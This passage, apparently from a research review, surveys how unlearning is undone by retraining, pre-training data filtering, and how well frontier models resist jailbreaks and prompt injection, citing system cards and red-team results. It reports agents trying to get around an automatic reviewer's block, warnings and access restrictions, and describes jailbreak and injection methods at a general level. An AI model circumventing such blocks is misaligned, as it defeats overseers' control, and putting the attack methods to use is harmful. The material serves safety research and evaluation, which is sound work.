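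There is some evidence for a similar reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) split the model's activations on the unlearned text into components. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changed those. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in them, but much less of the change in minor components.

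Their theory treats the network as approximately linear during retraining. The share of the change that retraining reverses in a component with variance σ² is then roughly

1 − exp( −cσ²T )

where T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change in one component, it has reversed only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning therefore does most of its work where further training can undo it fastest.

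### Shared sentence form and related facts

The content of the retraining data also matters. Unlearned material can return after a model is trained on harmless text, which is called benign relearning. The usual explanation is that the text shares a topic with the unlearned material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) reexamined a benchmark that supported this explanation and found that models had been trained more on some of its datasets than on others. When they equalised the amount of training and compared the highest recovery at any point, related text lost most of its advantage. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored the unlearned answers about as well as descriptions of the character did.

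They argue that sentence form matters more than topic in reviving unlearned outputs. To test this, they made Llama 2 7B unlearn facts about ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tried to revive the authors' names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, with answers that could include the unlearned names. Another contained questions asking for the names of different authors, in the same form as the unlearned questions. The matching form revived the names more effectively under all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, questions in the matching form revived names after only a few updates, while the questions about the same authors revived none.

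This suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid a kind of sentence. Training it on that kind of sentence about other subjects undid the avoidance, and the old answers returned. Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the unwanted examples into many different forms before unlearning them. This weakened benign relearning, sped up forgetting and preserved more of the model's general ability. TOFU is an unusually favourable case for this explanation, because its questions follow rigid patterns and the model learned its facts by fine-tuning, whereas a fact from pre-training may have appeared in hundreds of different sentences.

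A shared format may also help to explain Deeb and Roger's results, since their retraining and test questions were all multiple-choice. Their conclusion would still hold, because practice with a format can make a model more willing to answer but can't supply the date of an event.

An unlearned answer can return because the model works it out from other facts it knows. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, give the example of a model that has unlearned a patient's diabetes diagnosis. If the model still knows that the patient takes insulin and what insulin is for, it can infer the diagnosis. In their experiment with 12 invented people, gradient ascent on the target facts worked less well when the model had also learned related facts, and better when the related facts were unlearned too. Deeb and Roger's definition excludes facts that a model can infer, but a developer trying to remove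 dangerous knowledge can't ignore them so easily.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether it damages the model's other abilities. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that leaves those abilities intact. They looked for it in several open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

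One experiment tested Yi-6B with 100 successive unlearning requests involving scientific abstracts and computer code. Moderate gradient ascent reduced its accuracy on the unlearned text from 78.9% to 9.1%. Accuracy on similar text it was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, so the model seemed ruined. Attack prompts, worked examples and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore models in this state, but retraining on the unlearned text raised the two scores to 80.0% and 65.0%.

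Some of the 80.0% may reflect new learning from the retraining text. New learning can't easily explain the score on the text the model was supposed to keep, because the retraining didn't include that text. The network must still have had most of the necessary structure, even though no prompt could bring it out. Even a total failure to respond to prompts is therefore weak evidence of removal.

More aggressive gradient ascent caused irreversible forgetting, but it destroyed the model. Both scores fell to zero, and retraining raised them only to about 2%. Before retraining, accuracy alone hardly distinguished this model from the one that could recover, but its internal representations had moved much further, by an average distance of about 133 compared with 12.

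Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the unlearned text fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and they are right to be cautious, because they did not retrain this model on any of the unlearned text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of that text restored the models. The model also lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on the text it was supposed to keep.

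### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers can try to make unlearning resistant to later fine-tuning. Representation noising (RepNoise) adds noise to the internal representations of harmful text, so that less information remains for further training to recover. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates attempts to fine-tune the model and trains it to keep the unwanted knowledge suppressed afterwards. Meta-unlearning links the unwanted knowledge to related knowledge that the model keeps, so that attempts to restore the unwanted knowledge damage the related knowledge.

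None of these has proved durable. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model and reached accuracy as high as they got from the original model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) notes that TAR is sensitive to kinds of fine-tuning not used in its training, and that meta-unlearning can also become less effective under malicious fine-tuning. It also describes a 2026 comparison in which no earlier method withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the testers varied how they trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, say that several hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods. They didn't test TAR because it needs a lot of compute and is delicate, and because others had found that it damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

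Some newer unlearning methods do better on the held-out-facts test. Xiao and colleagues change the unlearning loss so that it acts on the minor components of the activations, where retraining reverses changes slowly. They combine this with an earlier technique, CIR, that removes the dominant directions from each gradient. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on hazardous questions about computer security. "MLP Breaking" is an unlearning loss that turns the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions.

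| Unlearning method | General knowledge | Held-out questions after unlearning | Held-out questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU, minor components | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR, minor components | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor components | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

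Guessing would give 25%, so the best combination kept most of the knowledge from returning, with almost no drop in general knowledge. By itself, the new loss lowered RMU's score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%, so the benefit came from using the two techniques together. These results cover only one form of retraining, and earlier defences looked strong until others tested them more widely.

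Researchers disagree about what makes unlearning hard to reverse. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) found that updates that take into account the structure of whole weight matrices led to less recovery than updates to each weight separately. It suggests this is because the unlearned representations had moved farther and so needed more training to return. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the choice of weights matters more than distance, and that the best weights to change are those that are important for the unwanted knowledge and unimportant for everything else.

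### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead discarded the old weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the teacher has unlearned something and the student starts from random weights, the student can copy the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the knowledge still stored in the teacher's weights.

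An experiment with small models illustrates the difference. The researchers trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the KL divergence between them was almost zero. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained from random weights to give the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern when they tried to make models unlearn multiplication and division.

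Models with nearly the same outputs can therefore hold very different amounts of hidden knowledge. This is a serious problem for any unlearning method that trains only on outputs, because even perfectly matching the outputs of a model that never learned the material did not remove the knowledge.

In practice, a developer has no ideal model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. Distillation slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases almost to the rate of a model that had never seen the material. It worked less well when the teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning.

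Training a new network from scratch is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of replacing it completely, then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

where β sets the scale of the noise. With α = 0, nothing changes, and with α and β both equal to 1, the student is a fresh network. A larger α makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could also unlearn the material first, at little extra cost.

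The evidence is weaker for realistic models. The relearning tests on language and arithmetic ran for 500 steps on models trained for the experiments. On Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the loss to too little repair, since they used data equal to only 0.015% of the original pre-training text.

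### Filtering the pre-training data

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. A quick search for listed terms cleared more than 90% of documents. In one version of the pipeline, a small classifier then checked some of the remaining documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

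They then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, across 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breakers and similar methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also quickly weakened the circuit breakers, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, because those models had no hidden knowledge to restore.

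O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about the value of this resistance, because someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand for little more money. They expect data to be the real obstacle, and note that producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. But they don't know how much effort an adversary would need to collect truly dangerous text, or how well a model would learn from it.

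Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it can't repair a model that already exists. It also depends on finding the right documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) says the main difficulty is getting accurate labels at a very large scale. It discusses an alternative that directs unwanted knowledge during training into chosen parameters, which developers can delete afterwards. In one earlier study, this worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples. A filter can also remove too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted words often appear in otherwise useful documents, and proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

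Replacing facts with falsehoods worked less well than omitting the facts. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about the filtered subject, expecting them to make the facts harder to learn. The documents slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. These tests are generally vulnerable to guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed those that other models could answer correctly without seeing the question.

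### Suppression during pre-training

A model trained on filtered data may still learn something about the unwanted subject from the text that remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a second defence during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents, which lowers the probability the model assigns to them. The paper uses medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and measures how much medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

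The table gives the amount in millions of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pre-training multiplied the amount of retraining needed to restore the knowledge by about 20, compared with 1.5 for unlearning afterwards. The advantage grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression in the largest model. That model's loss on general text was almost unchanged, but it did worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and slightly worse on general test questions.

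The resistance was still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to pre-train the largest model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well beyond that point, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

Document filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, where models withstood hundreds of millions of tokens. But the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and common terms, which probably takes much less text than learning enough specific facts to pass a test. Model size may matter as well. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which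 filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models.

### Knowledge in the prompt and harmful dispositions

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breakers stopped them from using it, so filtering and circuit breakers work well together. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

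How much this matters depends on who has the information. Someone who can find a document to give the model can usually read it without the model's help, although a capable model might still explain it or combine it with other sources. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the same property by training a model without certain hazardous knowledge and then giving trusted researchers access to a separate database.

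Filtering seems much less effective against harmful dispositions, such as a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text from pre-training data. After safety fine-tuning, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

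The two studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to dispositions but not to precise facts. A model can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, whereas insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that unlearning also works better on dangerous instructions than on prejudice or misleading persuasion. For the last two, there may be no identifiable body of text to remove.

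## How well current models resist adversarial steering

Removing facts from a model barely changes its willingness to help, so general-purpose models still depend on safety training to refuse harmful requests. Premise 3 is that this training does not cover all the contexts an adversary can reach. Most of the relevant controlled experiments used small open models, many from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of 2026 resist attacks much better, including some unlike those in their training, but expert testers have still got past the safeguards of at least one within hours.

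### Why safety training leaves gaps

Pre-training exposes a model to a vast range of languages, formats and kinds of writing. Safety training uses far fewer examples, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form it never learned to refuse. The failures researchers saw in 2024 in languages with little written material fit this explanation.

Safety training can also conflict with training to be helpful. Developers reward a model for following instructions, and a prompt can exploit this by including instructions that the model would violate by refusing. If the safety data consist mostly of plainly worded harmful requests, the model learns to prioritize refusal in those cases, but not necessarily when the prompt is more elaborate. Giving refusal more weight would help, but the model would also refuse more harmless requests.

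Greater capability does not reliably fix either problem. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compared models' scores on capability benchmarks with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies, who leads the red team (which simulates attacks on AI models) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), attributes the gains in safety to engineering investment instead.

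### Training a model to reason about written rules

Developers can cover more situations by teaching a model the rules themselves instead of only examples of obeying them. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in late 2024. Developers write rules for how the model should treat each kind of request. They then show a model these rules with a request and have it work out which rules apply before it answers. A second model, which can also see the rules, grades the results.

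The developers keep the best examples, remove the rules from the prompts, and fine-tune the model on the result, so it has to learn to recall and apply the relevant rules without being shown them. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that again has access to the rules.

A rule stated in words applies to what a request means, so it can cover requests in an unfamiliar form. If the model first works out what the user is asking for, an unusual disguise should matter less. Reasoning first also delays the decision to refuse, which a shallowly aligned model makes in the first few tokens of its reply. But the model can still misjudge the request, and an adversary who can influence its reasoning has another way to steer it.

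Published evidence suggests that reasoning helps models resist attacks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning well. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced the attack success rate, which xAI attributes to the model's ability to reason through the policy. On plainly harmful requests, the model answered almost none with or without reasoning, so that test couldn't show whether reasoning helped. The warning also works only while whoever runs the model keeps it in the prompt.

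In December 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5.2 with known jailbreaks. Compared with their predecessors, the version that reasons before answering did better and the version that answers immediately did worse, though some of the failures recorded for the latter were grading mistakes. These results are consistent with reasoning helping models resist jailbreaks, but the two versions may have differed in other ways.

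### GPT-6 Astra without its outer safeguards

The most useful results for premise 3 come from testing a model by itself, with attacks that its developer did not use in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such tests. OpenAI trained Astra on many varied examples of how its written principles apply in real situations, and against attacks written by other models. It then tested Astra without the classifiers and other protections used in production.

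On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five.

Comparisons like this can exaggerate progress, because testers often collect attacks that worked on earlier models. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on a random 5% of attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first model will score 0% on them and the second will score about 95%. OpenAI says this selection effect is why older models do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks, which cover biological risks, violence and cybersecurity.

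Astra's results are more persuasive because some of the attackers it faced were not used in its training. In each fixed test, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had produced none of Astra's training data, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates overall. In another test, attackers could read Astra's replies and adapt over several turns. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training, and Astra still resisted them better than earlier models did.

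This is evidence against the strongest reading of premise 3, that safety training protects only against attacks like those it included. It doesn't show that the training covers every possible attack, because the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and an outsider may think of something that neither set of attackers would try.

OpenAI scores the multi-turn test for a set number of attacker attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures security better than an average refusal rate because an adversary needs to succeed only once.

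The same problem arises with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take over an AI agent that reads it. On OpenAI's internal tests, the share of attempts resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Even at the higher rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. When a user tried to override the developer's instructions, a direct test of the conflict between obedience and safety, Astra resisted 99.99% of the time.

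The company Gray Swan ran an external test with 1,810 selected injection attacks. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at least one of 100 attempts against Astra would succeed 45% of the time. If attacks instead almost always succeed in a few scenarios and almost never in the rest, further attempts would add little. Unlike the jailbreak tests, this test used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of training.

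Two further tests, neither involving an adversary, measured whether Astra's training carried over to new situations. OpenAI built both after the training had finished. In the first, after an automatic reviewer blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block 5% of the time and Astra never did. In the second, the obstacle was a warning or an access restriction in the working environment, and Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%. The training clearly carried over beyond its examples, but less completely in the second setting, and OpenAI could not have predicted from the method which setting would be weaker.

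### The same model with and without classifiers

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in its next flagship release, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the two models refuse. Refusing more kinds of request can compensate for weaker resistance, but it doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising a disguised request.

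SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the model from the system around it more clearly than most published tests do. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One test measured whether the variants would help someone evade the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders.

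| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All production safeguards | 100% |
| Biological classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |

Anyone who tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score throughout. At first, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection, and the model's own training had almost no effect on this task. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request with the classifiers off, so the model's own safety on this task had almost disappeared between versions.

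The first version's failures varied in seriousness. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping, although SecureBio points out that this help could still apply to dangerous material.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations a week later. The quick rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 100% suggests that a small change is enough to make a model refuse a particular kind of request. The 100% after the update is also less informative than the earlier models' scores, because OpenAI knew about this failure when it prepared the update, and a repair aimed at one task may not extend to similar, untested tasks.

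The variant without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, close to the 72.8% scored by the equivalent variant of GPT-6 Astra. The underlying model therefore had the ability all along, and the variants differed in whether the model or something outside it blocked the task.

### What the outer layers add

Deployed systems usually include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model with safeguards that restrict its use in high-risk areas. When a dangerous request to Fable 5 fails, the failure may therefore be better evidence of how well the classifiers work than of what the model learned in training.

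Combining a model's refusals with an output classifier can let far fewer harmful requests succeed than either defense alone. Suppose a model refuses 91.5% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful replies that remain. If their failures are unrelated, only about 0.4% of harmful requests succeed. If the model refuses only 59%, about 2% succeed. The true rates are likely to be higher because real adversaries look for inputs that defeat both defenses at once.

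OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. The model refused only 59% of cybersecurity jailbreaks on its own, so much of its protection must have come from outside the model. The amount of harmful activity that gets through may have fallen by much less than a factor of ten. If the old safeguards had stopped 5% of it and the new ones stopped 50%, the amount getting through would have fallen only by about half.

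The two layers, model and system, are also becoming harder to separate. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests when the system signals that an account looks high-risk. Without that signal, Astra would behave less cautiously.

SecureBio notes that attackers may bypass the classifiers around a model, and that developers may switch them off for trusted users. Developers also change what these outer safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic set Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities, as it had with Claude Opus 5. Such a change can alter a measured success rate without changing how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

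### How long experts need

AISI usually tests whole systems, and it measures how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which Davies defines as a method that reliably gets accurate harmful information across the many exchanges a harmful project requires. Finding one is much harder than getting a single offensive reply.

By December 2025, Davies' team had broken the safeguards of every leading system it had tested. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have worked hardest on biological risks, which probably explains most of the difference. The gap supports premise 3, because it suggests that models resist misuse roughly to the extent that developers have deliberately worked to prevent it.

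Some models also improved quickly. The time needed rose 42-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between models released six months apart. This is close to the 40-fold difference in expert effort that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives for certain kinds of malicious request. AISI measured these times on complete systems, so some or all of the increase may have come from classifiers.

In 2026 the institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agentic tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same exercise. This is close to the earlier seven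 hours, but it doesn't mean that progress has stopped, since the tests concerned different models and possibly different subjects, and the testers had more experience.

Expert hours measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time. Using it afterwards can take minutes, until the developer discovers and blocks it. Automation is also making the measure less stable. UK AISI announced in February 2026 that an automated technique could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, a system that would take a person seven hours to jailbreak may not be much of an obstacle to someone with enough computing power.

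### Counting known attacks

Another way to compare generations is to try a collection of known jailbreaks on each new model. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks from the security company's collection worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

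The drop from 130 to 91 is a 30% fall in one generation. The drop to 11 is harder to interpret because the testing was incomplete and Fable 5 had its new classifiers. Old attacks also become less informative over time, since developers can train against them. When fewer of them work, known gaps are closing, but a new attack could still succeed easily. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

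People sometimes disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Soon after Fable 5's launch, an outsider claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that the result was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Unlike a single success rate, such a scale could distinguish a rude or slightly unsafe reply from one that gives real help with a serious crime.

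The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers 7,826 harmful aims and three Claude models. It counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. This guards against a judge that labels attacks successful too readily, but it also tends to give a lower success rate than a single judge would.

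### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without its outer safeguards. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems, which is roughly what one would expect if outer safeguards provide much of the protection in closed systems. The comparison doesn't measure their contribution exactly, because different companies build the two groups of models, and the makers of open-weight models may also invest less in safety training.

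Forcing the opening words of a response still works consistently against the main open-weight models. Some large reasoning models resist simple versions of this attack, but not versions tailored to them. Recovery training was meant to prevent these attacks, so either developers have not used it widely or it has not been enough. Users can also train the refusals away. The safety of these models depends on how much of it is built into the weights and how long it survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

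The same concern applies to closed models if someone steals them. The underlying model in SecureBio's tests kept its abilities, so a thief could run a copy without the outer layers and would have only its trained refusals to overcome. For a company that relies on outer safeguards, protecting the weights is therefore part of protecting the model from adversarial steering. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved weights and limits who can use them.

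## Competing views of how deep alignment training goes

A little retraining can remove a model's refusals, and researchers explain this in at least three ways. Some think post-training teaches a model little more than a style. Others think a model tends to return to what it learned in pre-training. Still others think post-training gives the model a character, whose traits appear well beyond the training examples. The three accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "depth" has a different meaning in each.

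### Learning a style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a few good examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%.

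The model learned to hold a conversation much more reliably than it learned to refuse. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed how to handle a toxic or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten of these with malicious intent.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze every layer of a pre-trained Llama 2 model and trained only a correction to its last step, which turns the final state h into a score for each token:

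scores = (W + ΔW) h

Here W is the original matrix and ΔW is the correction. Training minimised the KL divergence between the corrected model's predictions and those of the chat version. Because h comes from frozen layers, the correction can change which words the model picks but not how it processes the preceding text. Chen and colleagues call anything such a correction can learn superficial.

| Test | 7B pre-trained | 7B corrected | 7B chat | 13B pre-trained | 13B corrected | 13B chat |
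|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |

By this measure, the safety gain was entirely superficial. On average, the correction also recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The correction nearly closed the gap with the chat model over roughly the first ten tokens, but not later in the reply.

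The gap left by the correction seems to involve reasoning and combining information. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the corrected model copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and got each subtotal right, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

The safety result is weaker than the zeros make it look, because the test used plain requests from the same collection as the training requests, with no attack prompts. The correction is simple in form but large: for the smaller model, it is a matrix of about 131 million numbers. It could work only because the pre-trained model's final state already distinguished harmful requests from others. The experiment is good evidence that refusing plain requests takes little new computation, but it does not show whether the same is true of resisting disguised ones.

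A helpful style also doesn't make a model safe. Chen and colleagues found that the 7B model gave harmful replies to 84% of the requests after LIMA's training, up from 66%.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that having a pre-trained model makes this program much shorter. For mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes were enough to adapt some pre-trained models. Others needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach strong performance before post-training, but less than a kilobyte afterwards.

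If the surface view is right, the model already has the abilities an adversary wants to use, and the adversary only has to push it slightly towards a different way of responding. Attacks on the opening of a reply should then take little effort, and so should repairs.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, reply that post-training does more than this. In several families of open models, performance improved as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, and suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". But they tested ability rather than refusal, so safety could still be mostly superficial even if they are right about abilities such as mathematics.

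### Springing back to pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They treat a language model as a compression program. If a model assigns probability p to a token, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one eighth takes three bits. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

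A finite model can't compress everything equally well. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset for pre-training, a small one for alignment and a still smaller one that disturbs the model. They prove that, as the disturbance grows, the model's fit to each of the first two datasets worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further:

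(size of dataset) × (change in KL divergence from it) ≈ the same for both datasets

Suppose the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data. A disturbance that raises the model's loss by 0.0001 bits per token on pre-training text would then raise it by about one bit per token on aligned replies, roughly halving the probability of each token. The model would lose much of its alignment while almost everything else stayed intact.

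Ji and colleagues say the proof's main limitation is its assumption that the text in each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution. The proof also treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together. Real training happens in stages, with alignment near the end, when a small dataset can have far more influence than its size suggests.

The experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' replies and later versions on earlier versions' replies. Training later versions on earlier replies gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions wrote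 more predictable replies, which are easier for any model to imitate.

The other prediction is rebound. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Their safer starting point could explain why they lost safety faster, but not why they ended up less safe. Rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pre-training. However, the unsafe examples directly trained the models to give unsafe replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate whether models return to their pre-trained behaviour by themselves.

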